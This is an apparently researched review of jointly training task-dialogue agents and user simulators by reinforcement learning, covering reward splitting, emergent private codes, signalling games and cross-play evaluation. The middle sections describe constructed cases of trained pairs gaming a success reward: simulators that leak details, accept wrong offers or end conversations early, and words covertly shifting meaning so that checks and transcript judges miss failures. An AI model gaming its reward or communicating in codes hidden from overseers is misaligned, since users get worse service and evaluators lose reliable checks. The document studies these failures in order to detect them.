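| Liu and Lane | 35.3 | 50.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Papangelis and colleagues | 46.30 | – | – | 66.30 |
| Takanobu and colleagues | 49.7 | 51.1 | 66.6 | 70.1 |
| Tseng and colleagues | 58.02 | 70.67 | 71.57 | 73.04 |
| Liu and colleagues | 83.0 | 86.5 | 92.9 | 91.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 91.0 | – | 97.1 | – |

In every study that tried both, training the simulator and the agent produced more successes than training the agent alone. But a better simulator also raises joint success. When Takanobu and colleagues trained only the simulator, success rose from 49.7% to 60.2%. When they trained only the agent, it rose to just 51.1%. The main obstacle was evidently that the simulator described its goal badly. Fixing that makes the agent's practice more useful, but it doesn't directly help real customers, who will still leave things out.

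They also paired an agent and a simulator that had each been trained separately with a fixed partner. This pair succeeded 58.7% of the time, slightly less often than the trained simulator with the original agent. Its bookings also met the stated constraints less often than before any reinforcement learning. Each policy had improved with a different partner from the one it now had, which is a good argument for training the two together.

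Liu and Lane gave both parties the same reward throughout, so their results show the benefit of joint training but not the effect of splitting rewards. The 64.7% comes from an actor-critic method. The plain policy-gradient method reached 61.1% with the same joint training, so the choice of learning algorithm accounted for 3.6 points. The actor-critic simulator was also more rigid, and Liu and Lane describe it as more likely to get stuck once a conversation had gone wrong.

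The results of Papangelis and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the reward either, because all their jointly trained pairs received the same mixture of shared success and individual penalties. The pairs differed in whether they practised in full sentences. The pair that trained by exchanging structured actions succeeded 52.56% of the time once it had to use sentences, compared with 66.30% for the pair that had practised in sentences. Supervised training on structured actions gave 44.23%. Each figure is an average over three rounds of training and testing.

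Takanobu and colleagues come closest to directly testing the split. When the user simulator and the dialogue agent both received the sum of all three rewards, the success rate was 66.6%. Splitting the rewards raised it to 70.1%. Some of the gain may come from better predictions, because the split version had three critics and the pooled version had one. The pooled reward also included the role-specific rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well a plain reward for success would have worked.

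They also tried Liu and Lane's alternating method, which reached 64.6%. It apparently used the split reward too, since the paper describes it as single-party training in turns, and in single-party training each policy received its own reward plus the global one. If so, a split reward with alternating updates did slightly worse than a pooled reward with simultaneous updates, so the split alone doesn't explain the 70.1%.

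Tseng and colleagues compared a shared reward for success with role-specific rewards for every turn. When the user simulator and the agent both learned, the turn rewards raised the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points. When only the agent learned, they lowered it slightly, from 70.67% to 70.34%. They had a clearer effect on how often the agent offered a suitable place or train, which rose from 82.83% to 86.49% in joint training.

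After tuning, the agent's turn rewards were mostly penalties. It earned nothing for a new question or a successful offer, but lost 1 or 5 for failing to provide one. Only a correct answer to the customer's questions earned a positive reward, of 2.5. In further experiments with little data for a new domain, training with turn rewards cut the agent's rate of missing or wrong answers from 37.0% to 9.5%, and the simulator's rate of repeating information from 10.1% to 1.5%. The turn rewards clearly improved the behaviour they measured, but these experiments did not test a shared reward, which might have done the same.

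### Why the reward comparisons disagree

In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the simplest reward did best, leading to 92.9% success compared with 91.6% for a synthetic reward. The simplest reward gave both parties 1 for every turn of a successful conversation and 0 for every turn of a failed one. The synthetic reward, modelled on the two earlier designs, was calculated separately for each turn. It added 0.1 for each request, subtracted 0.5 for each repetition and included the share of the task completed.

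Chance could explain this disagreement. Each of the three comparisons used 1,000 test goals. The observed difference was 3.5 percentage points for Takanobu and colleagues, 1.5 for Tseng and colleagues and −1.3 for Liu and colleagues. If each figure came from a single run, the standard errors of these differences would be about 2.1, 2.0 and 1.2 points, so none of the differences would be as large as two standard errors.

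Results also vary between training runs with the same settings. Cheng and colleagues repeated their joint training five times, and the success rate ranged from 95.7% to 98.5%. When they added a small bonus for fluent sentences to the reward, it ranged from 79.6% to 96.9% over five runs. Because these ranges overlap, comparing a single run of each design could have made the worse one look better.

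If the disagreement is real, the starting level may explain part of it. Tseng and colleagues used a network with about 11 million parameters and no large-scale pretraining, and their pair started at 58% success. Liu and colleagues started from a small version of the language model GPT-2, and their pair reached 83% with supervised training alone. When five conversations in six already succeed, the simple reward mostly reinforces what the policies did in those conversations, and most of those actions are good. When only half succeed, the failed conversations contain many good actions and the successful ones many poor ones, so feedback on individual turns can help more. The results of Cheng and colleagues fit this pattern. Their pretrained models rose from 91.0% to an average of 97.1% with a shared reward of 1 or 0, although their fluency and coherence scores got worse.

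The scale of the rewards also matters. Liu and colleagues tried a third version that used a sigmoid function to map the synthetic reward to between 0 and 1, making it comparable with the simple reward. Success fell by 5.2 points to 86.4%, a bigger change than any of the three studies gained by changing which policy received which reward. A likely reason is that the sigmoid turns −0.5 into 0.38, 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73, so even bad turns earn a positive reward. Because the update rule doesn't subtract an average, training then makes both good and bad actions more probable.

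Two of the comparisons, by Tseng and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, also changed how often feedback arrived, because they compared a shared result for the whole conversation with separate scores for each turn. An advantage for either design could come from the frequency of the feedback, its content or the split. In the work by Tseng and colleagues, the turn rewards also had many more values to tune, which may have favoured the turn rewards.

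The effect of model capacity is harder to judge. Liu and colleagues suggest that choosing good actions and writing good sentences conflict less in a large pretrained model. Their success rate was 92.9% when the reward updated everything the agent generated, including its estimate of the user's goal and its wording, and 90.6% when it updated only the choice of action. Tseng and colleagues updated only the actions, so the two studies differ in this respect too. Neither study tested both reward designs at several model sizes, which would be needed to separate the effect of capacity from that of pretraining.

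### What the human judges saw

The success rates in the table mostly come from conversations between partners that had trained together, so they can include gains that depend on the partner. For example, the success rate of Liu and colleagues' agent dropped from 92.9% to 84.1% when the agent talked to the simulator as it was before reinforcement learning.

Takanobu and colleagues also had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare conversations. Each worker read a user goal and two conversations about it, one from the pair with split rewards and one from another pair. Templates turned the programs' structured actions into sentences. Five workers judged each comparison, with 100 goals for each of the other pairs. By majority vote on task success, the split-reward pair won 64 comparisons and lost 12 against the pair trained in alternating blocks, won 70 and lost 11 against the separately trained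 policies, and won 68 and lost 6 against the supervised ones.

These judges read transcripts and never talked to the agent, so they could see whether a conversation looked successful but not whether the agent would have understood their own requests. They also did not compare the pair with one trained on pooled rewards, so their judgements support the training method as a whole but do not test the effect of splitting the rewards. Their preference was weaker for the agent's own turns than for the outcome of the conversation. On the quality of those turns, the agent won 49 comparisons against the separately trained policies and lost 28, which was not a significant difference.

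The 14 assessors for Tseng and colleagues also read finished conversations. They preferred the jointly trained pair to the supervised one for completing the task in 74% of cases, and judged its simulator more human-like in 70.5%. But the supervised simulator was a weak baseline. In one published example, it gives the same arrival time nine times. Training that stops such repetition will make a simulator look more human, whether or not it also leads to habits that real customers don't share.

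### Language models since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison for task dialogues between current language models while changing only whether the reward is split. Many developers avoid training the agent against a simulator that keeps changing. Phan and colleagues, for example, freeze the simulator before the agent starts to learn. Most recent work on joint training is on recommender systems, in which an agent searches a catalogue and suggests products to a simulated shopper.

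Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SimRec*, trained such a recommender from a language model with 4 billion parameters. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a common method that needs no critic. It runs several conversations for the same task and compares each reward R_i with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every word the model generates in conversation i receives the same advantage. In one version, the recommender practised with a fixed outside model. In another, called self-play, one model played both roles and was trained on its words in both using a single shared reward, so GRPO did not separate the shopper's contribution from the recommender's.

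The results were mixed. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how high the wanted product appeared in the search results. On one dataset, self-play scored 34.72, compared with 35.42 for the fixed simulator. On a second, self-play scored 19.77, below both the fixed simulator's 24.72 and the 22.94 that the same model had scored before training. With a simpler search engine, self-play did better on the first dataset (27.88 to 24.02) and slightly worse on the second. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two versions also differ in the simulator's stability and ability, and in whether the roles share parameters.

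They also tested the value of intermediate rewards. After 500 training steps, the full reward led to the right final recommendation in 17.22% of cases. Without the reward for using tools, the figure was 14.34%, and without the reward for finding good candidates, it was 14.58%. Removing the reward for the final recommendation lowered it by about the same amount. Frequent feedback can evidently still help a pretrained model, contrary to what the results of Liu and colleagues might suggest. But all these rewards concern the recommender's job, and the test didn't vary how the rewards were split between the two roles.

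*Self-Distilled Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Agentic Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward between two language models, a recommender and a user simulator. The recommender gains when it suggests the right item and loses when it suggests a wrong one, by an amount that grows with the simulator's rating of the item. The simulator gains by accepting the right item or rejecting a wrong one. If the recommender suggests the right item and the simulator rates it only 0.2 out of 1, the recommender gains 0.6 and the simulator loses about 0.6.

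Wang and colleagues exclude from training any turn in which the simulator accepts a wrong item, because the real user might have liked the item without having come across it. This is reasonable given their data, but it also removes the penalty for a simulator that accepts items too readily. They report better recommendations and a closer match to users than existing systems achieved. These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of splitting the rewards.

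Other researchers try to calculate each party's share of the credit. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* removes one model from a team and measures how much the result changes. This often helped pairs of models on mathematical problems, though the gains varied with the model and the dataset. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a global reward for accuracy, a reward for using tools well, and a share of the credit based on the Shapley value. The Shapley value is a party's average contribution over all the orders in which the team could assemble. This combination resembles Takanobu and colleagues' split, except that a calculation replaces some of the handwritten rules.

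Neither calculation transfers directly to a customer and an agent. If v is the value of a successful booking and neither party can achieve anything alone, each has a Shapley value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(v - 0) = \tfrac{v}{2}$$

The simulator and the agent each receive half the reward, whatever either did in the conversation, so they are again sharing one reward. To learn anything from the comparison, a developer would have to replace one party instead of removing it, for example by rerunning the same task with the simulator from before joint training.

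## Why shared success does not pin down a human way of talking

A jointly trained pair can reach 100% success while talking in a way that no customer could follow. Suppose, in a small signalling game, that the user's goal is always "Japanese", "Italian" or "Thai". The simulator knows the goal and sends the agent one of those three words. The agent sees only the word and books a restaurant. Both receive 1 if the cuisine matches the goal and 0 if it doesn't.

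A one-to-one code gives each goal its own word. With three goals and three words, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such codes. The simulator and the agent succeed 100% of the time with any of them, as long as both use the same one, but only one of the six is ordinary English. The table shows what happens when a human customer replaces the simulator.

| Agent's code | Number of such codes | Success with its training partner | Success with a human customer |
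|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Two words swapped | 3 | 100% | 33% |
| All three words reassigned | 2 | 100% | 0% |

If training starts from random behaviour, every code is equally likely to emerge, so the average success with a human customer is one in three. The same average applies when the simulator from one pair talks to the agent from another pair that trained independently. With n goals and n words, the average is 1/n, because the second pair's code links any given word to the right goal with probability 1/n. An agent that ignored the word and guessed would do equally well, so on average the training gives no benefit outside the pair.

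The number of possible codes grows quickly with the number of meanings. Liu and Lane's restaurant data has 91 types of food, which would allow about 10¹⁴⁰ one-to-one codes. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained a speaker to guide a listener to one of three landmarks using 20 symbols, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes. Pairs that trained together did well, but a speaker and a listener from separate runs could not communicate.

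Some pairs never reach a perfect code. According to *How signaling conventions are established* (2021), a simple form of reinforcement learning fails to find one in about 9% of simulated runs with three goals, 21% with four and 59% with eight. For example, the simulator might use one word for both Japanese and Italian food, and the agent might always respond to it with a Japanese restaurant. With three equally common goals, the pair then gets stuck at 67% success.

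### Codes as conventions

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games* describes his model as the simplest case, in which one sender and one receiver have identical interests. Lewis wanted to explain conventions without assuming that anyone had agreed on them. Bertrand Russell had already pointed out that people who could not yet speak could hardly have met to agree on what to call things.

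The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises Lewis's view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. In his full definition, a regularity in behaviour is a convention when everyone follows it and expects everyone else to. They have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and they want everyone to conform as long as nearly everyone does. They would also want everyone to follow some incompatible alternative if nearly everyone followed that instead. All of this must be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls this account still arguably the received view in philosophy.

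A bad code lasts because it is self-perpetuating. Suppose the simulator and the agent have swapped "Japanese" and "Italian". If only the agent went back to ordinary English, it would book the wrong cuisine for two of the three goals, and success would fall from 100% to 33%. The same would happen if only the simulator went back. In game theory this is a strict Nash equilibrium, a state in which any party that changes its behaviour alone gets less reward. Both would have to change together, but each party's update follows only the effect of its own change.

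Two neural networks don't obviously have expectations or common knowledge, so they may not meet Lewis's full definition. Several philosophers think the definition demands too much. Tyler Burge argued that an isolated society whose members believe theirs is the only possible language still follows a convention, because their language is arbitrary whether or not they realize it. On that view, a trained pair can have a convention too. The convention is private if it works for the pair but outsiders don't share it.

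### An experiment with invented languages

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether a shared reward leads two programs to a human-like language. One program, the answerer, could see an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (64 possible objects). The other, the questioner, had to find out two of these three attributes, such as colour and shape, and only it knew which two. Like a dialogue agent talking to a customer, the questioner had to ask because the other side had the information.

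In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer sent one back. The symbols had no meaning at the start. The questioner then named the two values, and both programs received a reward of 1 if the questioner was right and −10 if it was wrong. Kottur and colleagues trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest, where guessing would succeed one time in 16.

| Questioner's symbols | Answerer's symbols | Answerer's memory of earlier rounds | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
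|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It used its two symbols to identify the whole object, and the questioner looked up the values it needed. Symbol 14 followed by 31 meant a red, filled triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The pair had no code for an object that wasn't in the training data.

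When the questioner had 3 symbols and the answerer had 12, the questioner conveyed the whole task with its first symbol, and its second question served no purpose. The meaning of the answerer's symbols depended on the task and the round. Their meanings became stable only when the answerer had 4 symbols and no memory. Symbol 1 then always meant blue in reply to a question about colour.

The reward and the training success rate were the same in all three settings. Restricting symbols and memory made the language more orderly, but a person would still have needed a list of what each symbol meant. The experiment is limited as evidence about dialogue agents because it tested new objects, not new partners, and the programs started without any human language. It therefore shows that a success reward doesn't select a human-like language, but it doesn't show that the reward will destroy one that a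 program already has.

*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of such experiments, describes a similar result with photographs. Two programs learned to communicate about which of two pictures was the target, using pictures from about 500 categories. They later did nearly as well with images of random noise. Their symbols evidently didn't mean "dog" or "car", and probably compared simple visual properties of the two images. Lazaridou and Baroni conclude that such programs develop a code sufficient for the task, and that expecting more is wishful thinking.

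### What the policy gradient leaves out

The mathematics of the restaurant game leads to the same conclusion. Let g be the goal, w the word and a the booking. The simulator's policy is μ with parameters ω, and the agent's is π with parameters φ. Their expected reward is

$$J = \sum_{g,w,a} p(g)\,\mu_\omega(w \mid g)\,\pi_\phi(a \mid w)\,R(g,a)$$

Here p(g) is the share of conversations with goal g. The reward R depends on the goal and the booking but not on the word used. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) makes this point about games of this kind. If both policies swap the words "Japanese" and "Italian", the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so J doesn't change.

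The simulator's gradient is

$$\nabla_\omega J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\omega \log \mu_\omega(w \mid g)\; q_\phi(g,w)\big], \qquad q_\phi(g,w) = \sum_a \pi_\phi(a \mid w)\,R(g,a)$$

The weight q is the probability that the current agent books the right cuisine after receiving w. To reward the simulator for being intelligible to outsiders, a developer would need a second weight that uses a human listener's probabilities h(a | w) in place of the agent's:

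$$q_h(g,w) = \sum_a h(a \mid w)\,R(g,a)$$

J has no such term. Similarly, the agent's gradient depends on how the current simulator uses each word, not on how customers use it.

Pretraining on human dialogues sets the starting values of ω and φ, but it adds no term to J either. Jacob and colleagues worked out how far a good start helps in a game with two goals and two words. Let u be the probability that the simulator picks the human word for its goal, and v the probability that the agent gives a word its human meaning. If the goals are equally common, the pair succeeds when both parties follow human usage or both reverse it:

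$$J = uv + (1-u)(1-v), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial u} = 2v - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial v} = 2u - 1$$

Jacob and colleagues' derivatives are half this size, which affects only the speed of learning. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the outcome depends on the starting value of u + v. If it is above 1, both probabilities rise to 1 and the pair learns the human code. If it is below 1, both fall to 0 and the pair still succeeds every time, but with the meanings reversed.

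If pretraining brings both the agent and the simulator to 0.9, the pair starts at 82% success, and joint training removes the remaining errors in favour of human usage. If the agent instead starts at 0.7 and the simulator at 0.2, the agent initially favours human usage but ends up reversing both words, because the simulator starts further below one half than the agent starts above it.

The reward therefore pushes the pair toward whichever code they are already closer to. It corrects a small drift only because the partner still uses the words in the human way. After a larger drift, the same reward strengthens the private code instead. A real language model has no single u or v, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests that rare words are most at risk, since pretraining gives the simulator and the agent only a weak preference for their usual meanings.

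A penalty per turn can even make a private code earn more reward than human language. Liu and Lane's data has 91 types of food, five areas and three price ranges, or 1,365 combinations. A simulator and agent with enough symbols could give each combination its own symbol and convey in one turn what a customer might say in three. If the penalty is 1 per turn, both gain 2 by using the private code. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that programs pretrained on human language can drift substantially from it when rewarded for a non-linguistic task.

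### Easier customers and shifted meanings

The pair can also succeed in ordinary language if the simulator becomes unrealistically easy to serve. In a constructed example, the simulator opens with "I'd like a Japanese restaurant in the centre, for two people at seven on Friday, and please give me the phone number." The agent replies, "I've booked a table at Sakura. The number is 555 0142." If every training conversation succeeds after a single exchange like this, the agent never learns to ask a question. When a person writes "Can you find me somewhere nice on Friday?", it may just book the first restaurant in the database.

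Even before joint training, language models playing users tend to put more into each turn than people do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes this to the training that turns language models into good assistants, which also makes them cooperative and structured when they play users. Its own simulator, UserLM-8b, was meant to be more realistic, but in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues it gave 4.8 identifying details per turn, such as order numbers, while people gave 2.6. Joint training with a penalty for each turn would reward this tendency.

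A simulator can also leak information that the agent was supposed to elicit. This goes beyond making a long request, because a real customer might not know the information or think it relevant. If the simulator playing Mei Davis, the τ-bench customer, opened with her preference for the larger saving, the agent would expect a conflict before checking the rules. If the simulator is told that a phone is in airplane mode, it could reveal this at once, and the agent would never practise finding the fault.

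The simulator can also take the shortcut of accepting whatever the agent offers. Zhou and colleagues found that people complained more when things went wrong, while simulators often politely tried something else. As a simulator, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that when a simulator agrees with an agent's errors, the agent can learn to seek the simulator's approval instead of completing the task.

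The simulator may also be able to end the conversation when that helps both parties earn the reward. Liu and Lane's simulator, for example, has an action for ending the conversation. In τ-bench, some customers ask for something that the rules forbid, so the database should stay unchanged. If the simulator said goodbye immediately, both parties would succeed on the database check, but the agent would get no practice in refusing a request.

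Private codes are easiest to overlook when the sentences still sound natural. Jacob and colleagues studied a strategy game in which an instructor program sent orders to an executor program that controlled the units. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common instructions in a set written by people, such as "attack with dragon", so every message was well formed. Pairs trained together still came to use some instructions in ways that didn't match their ordinary meaning.

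A second constructed example shows how this might look in the restaurant task. The simulator's goal is Japanese food, and it says, "We'd like somewhere relaxed in the centre, for two at seven on Friday." The agent answers, "I know a relaxed place, and your table is booked." It has chosen a Japanese restaurant because the simulator and agent have come to use "relaxed" to mean Japanese and "lively" to mean Italian. The database check passes, and a judge who read the transcript without seeing the goal would find nothing wrong. But a customer who wanted Italian food and asked for somewhere relaxed would be booked into a Japanese restaurant.

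### Which rewards close which routes

A role-specific reward constrains only the behavior it measures. The table compares a shared reward for task success with the reward split used by Takanobu and colleagues, which also rewards the simulator for expressing its full goal and the agent for meeting the goal as the simulator described it.

| Route to success | Shared reward only | With Takanobu's split |
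|---|---|---|
| Private code | Open | Closed for structured actions, open for wording |
| Ordinary wording with a shifted meaning | Open | Open, unless a separate program checks the sentences |
| Stating everything at once | Open | Open |
| Leaking information | Open | Open |
| Accepting a wrong offer | Closed for anything in a fixed goal | Closed for anything in a fixed goal |
| Ending the conversation early | Open if the correct result is no change | Closed if the simulator has to express its whole goal first |

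The split penalises a simulator that uses "cheap" to mean Japanese food, because the checking program compares structured actions with the goal. Suppose a language model instead chose the action "inform: food is Japanese" and then put it into words. The action would count as expressing the constraint even if the sentence was "somewhere relaxed", so both parties would earn full reward. To prevent this, the checking program would have to check the sentence itself and stay fixed during training.

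Stating everything at once earns a slightly higher reward under Takanobu's values. Each party gets 42 for a flawless booking in three turns and 40 for one in five. The turn-level rules of Tseng and colleagues have the opposite effect, perhaps by accident. A turn with one new constraint earns as much as a turn with four, so the simulator has an incentive to spread its constraints over several turns.

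A reward for completeness makes leaks harder to stop, because every disclosure counts as progress. A developer could penalise the simulator for volunteering certain details before the agent asks, or could withhold those details from the simulator.

Fixing the simulator's goal prevents it from changing its request to suit the agent. Liu and Lane choose the goal before the conversation and keep it fixed, so the dialogue fails if the simulator accepts an Italian restaurant when the goal is a Japanese one. Wang and colleagues go further by rewarding the simulator directly for rejecting a wrong item.

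Even a fixed goal covers only what the developer wrote into it. If three restaurants match and the simulator always takes the first, it loses no reward, and the agent never learns to describe the others. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 33% of the conversations that had earned full reward to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. No simulator took part in those conversations, yet the official check evidently still missed things that mattered to the people judging them.

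The most thorough split removes the agent's success from the simulator's reward. Phan and colleagues do this and also freeze the simulator, so the two cannot develop a code together, but the agent still has only one partner. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) found in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* that a policy trained against a single simulator transferred poorly to other simulators and to real users.

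### When co-adaptation is useful

Co-adaptation is not harmful in itself. Ordinary English is a convention, and people often form new conventions with regular partners. They can do this without discussion, like the two men in David Hume's example who match their strokes in a rowing boat. A regular customer can save time by asking a waiter for "the usual", even though other people wouldn't know which order that meant. The customer can still order from other waiters, and the waiter can still serve other customers. A trained pair might also keep the ordinary meanings of words alongside its own, but a reward for joint success doesn't require it to.

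Much of what the two programs learn from each other may also help real customers. An agent that practises with a simulator that forgets to mention the area can learn to ask for it, which is just as useful when a person forgets. In the two-word game, if both parties start close to human usage, joint training makes them follow it more consistently.

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to produce and interpret descriptions in a human-defined language while they learned their tasks. These agents outperformed others that invented their own codes, and they adapted better to new partners. This is good evidence that agents can succeed at a task and still be intelligible to people. But they learned the human-defined language through additional training on descriptions, not from the task reward.

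The older dialogue systems also left little room for private codes. Takanobu and colleagues' simulator could not swap one value for another. Liu and Lane's could, but the reward updated only its choice of action, so the values could have shifted only as a side effect. In principle, a pair could have encoded information in the order of its actions, but this would have gained it little, since the simulator could already output "Japanese" and the pretrained agent usually interpreted it correctly.

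Private codes are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gains in those systems, although the risk was greater for Liu, Ou and colleagues, whose reward also updated the wording. More plausibly, the simulators became easier customers. A simulator can state everything it wants at once, or accept the first suitable restaurant, without new vocabulary. Both are choices of action, which all these systems trained.

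## Testing each policy with partners it was not trained with

The simplest way to find out whether a pair's success depends on the pairing is to break up the pair. In a cross-play test, each agent talks to several simulators about the same user goals, including simulators it never practised with. The results form a table with a row for each agent and a column for each simulator. Suppose a developer repeats joint training n times from different random starting points, and S_ij is the success rate of the agent from run i with the simulator from run j. The cross-play gap is the average for trained pairs minus the average for mixed pairs:

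$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}$$

In the three-word restaurant game, trained pairs succeed 100% of the time and mixed pairs 33% on average, a gap of 67 percentage points. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a simpler game, in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Players who train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Players from different training runs have usually settled on different levers, so they average about 0.11.

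A gap of zero doesn't prove that an agent is ready for customers, because all the runs use the same reward and pretraining data and can develop the same habits. If the simulator in every run learns to state its whole goal at once, mixed pairs do as well as pairs that trained together, even though no agent has learned to ask a question. Mixing runs reveals arbitrary habits, such as private codes, but not shortcuts that the reward encourages in every run. To find those, a developer needs a partner from outside the training method, such as a rule-based simulator or, better, a person.

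New partners may also be harder or easier than the training partner, which changes the score for any agent. The agent from before reinforcement learning provides a baseline. Let A₀ be that agent, A₁ the same agent after training, U the simulator it practised with and V a new partner. The share of the training gain that survives the change of partner is

$$\rho = \frac{S(A_1, V) - S(A_0, V)}{S(A_1, U) - S(A_0, U)}$$

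If training raised success by 20 points with U and by 5 points with V, the ratio is 0.25, meaning a quarter of the gain carried over to V. A ratio near 1 means the agent learned something generally useful, and a negative ratio means training made it worse with other partners. The ratio is unreliable when the gain with U is small.

### Handcrafted partners

An early version of this test comes from English and Heeman (2005), in *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants*. Their two programs had to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. Each program had private preferences, such as wanting a lamp if there was a red couch. It could propose an item, accept or reject one, point out that a proposal violated a preference, or hand over the turn. Both programs received the same score at the end:

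$$o = w_1 S - w_2 L$$

S is the quality of the chosen furniture, minus deductions for violating either side's preferences, and L is the length of the dialogue. The weights w₁ and w₂ are positive.

Neither program had any pretraining, so each first learned to respond to a partner that was still behaving almost arbitrarily. English and Heeman found that the odd habits of these early policies could persist and keep both programs from learning an effective strategy. To prevent this, they had each program choose a random legal action 80% of the time at first, and lowered this exploration rate over 200 rounds of 200 dialogues. A partner that acts mostly at random has few habits to adapt to, so each program could learn some generally sensible behaviour before it adjusted to the other's policy.

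This worked only some of the time. With w₂ set to a tenth of w₁, 63% of the pairs reached a score of about 44.8. The others scored lower, mainly because their dialogues were longer; the quality of the furniture hardly varied. English and Heeman therefore trained ten pairs at a time and kept the best one. Over ten such sets, the best pairs averaged 44.90, close to the 45.04 of the best pair of handcrafted policies. Selecting pairs by their joint score favours policies that work well together, whether or not they would work well with other partners.

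They then tested the agent from each winning pair with six handcrafted partners. The furniture was about as good as when the handcrafted policies talked to each other, but the dialogues were generally longer. The agents had evidently learned the task, though some of their efficiency depended on the partner they had trained with.

English and Heeman call the agents robust, which is fair for this task. But the agents had little opportunity to develop a private code, because every action had a fixed meaning and each program represented the situation with only five yes-or-no facts. English and Heeman had also modified the handcrafted partners to handle unexpected moves, and they did not test the agents with people.

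A policy's score can depend heavily on the partner it is tested with. In 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained flight-booking agents against three fixed statistical user simulators in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*. Each agent earned up to 50 points for each of four travel details and lost one point for every action. The simplest simulator based its reply only on the agent's last action. An agent trained with it scored 129.9 with that simulator, well above the 108.2 of the best handcrafted system. The same agent scored 62.9 with a simulator that also tracked the simulated user's goal.

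The failure appeared in only one direction, since agents trained with the better simulators also did well with the simplest one. All three agents scored about the same with the simplest simulator, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have missed the failure.

### Six pairings over 1,000 goals

Liu and colleagues tested enough pairings to calculate how much of the gain from joint training remained when an agent worked with a simulator it had not trained with. They used two simulators: the original, which had learned only from recorded dialogues, and a trained simulator, which had learned from them and then practised with the original agent. They used three agents: the original, a solo-trained agent that had practised only with the original simulator, and a jointly trained agent that had practised with the trained simulator. Each pairing attempted 1,000 user goals.

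| Agent | Success with the original simulator | Success with the trained simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| Solo-trained | 86.5% (practice partner) | 90.1% |
| Jointly trained | 84.1% | 92.9% (practice partner) |

The jointly trained agent's success drops by 8.8 points when it switches to the original simulator. Part of this drop occurs because the original simulator is a harder partner for every agent. The original agent loses 3.9 points with it, and the solo-trained agent loses 3.6. If the simulator's difficulty also accounts for 3.9 points of the jointly trained agent's drop, the remaining 4.9 points come from separating the agent from the simulator it trained with.

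With the trained simulator, the jointly trained agent does 6.0 points better than the original agent. With the original simulator, it does only 1.1 points better, so it keeps about 18% of its gain. The solo-trained agent gained 3.5 points with the simulator used in its training and 3.2 points with the trained simulator, which was new to it, so it keeps about 91% of its gain.

Some of these differences could be chance. For a success rate p over N goals, the standard error is

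$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error over 1,000 goals is 0.8 points for a rate of 92.9% and 1.2 points for a rate of 84.1%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 1.4 points. A difference of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Exceeds two standard errors? |
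|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained agent, trained simulator against original simulator | 8.8 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Jointly trained against original agent, with the trained simulator | 6.0 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Jointly trained against original agent, with the original simulator | 1.1 | 1.7 | No |
| Solo-trained against original agent, with the original simulator | 3.5 | 1.6 | Yes, narrowly |
| Solo-trained against jointly trained agent, with the original simulator | 2.4 | 1.6 | No |

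These figures don't establish whether joint training made the agent better or worse with the original simulator. The 18% is also very uncertain, because a range of two standard errors either side of the 1.1 points puts the surviving share anywhere from below zero to about 70%.

The evidence that the agents depend somewhat on their partners is stronger. The two trained agents average 89.7% success with the simulators they trained with and 87.1% with each other's, a cross-play gap of 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.0. The jointly trained agent beats the solo-trained one with the trained simulator but does worse than it with the original simulator, although Liu and colleagues attribute the jointly trained agent's higher success to learning from a better simulator.

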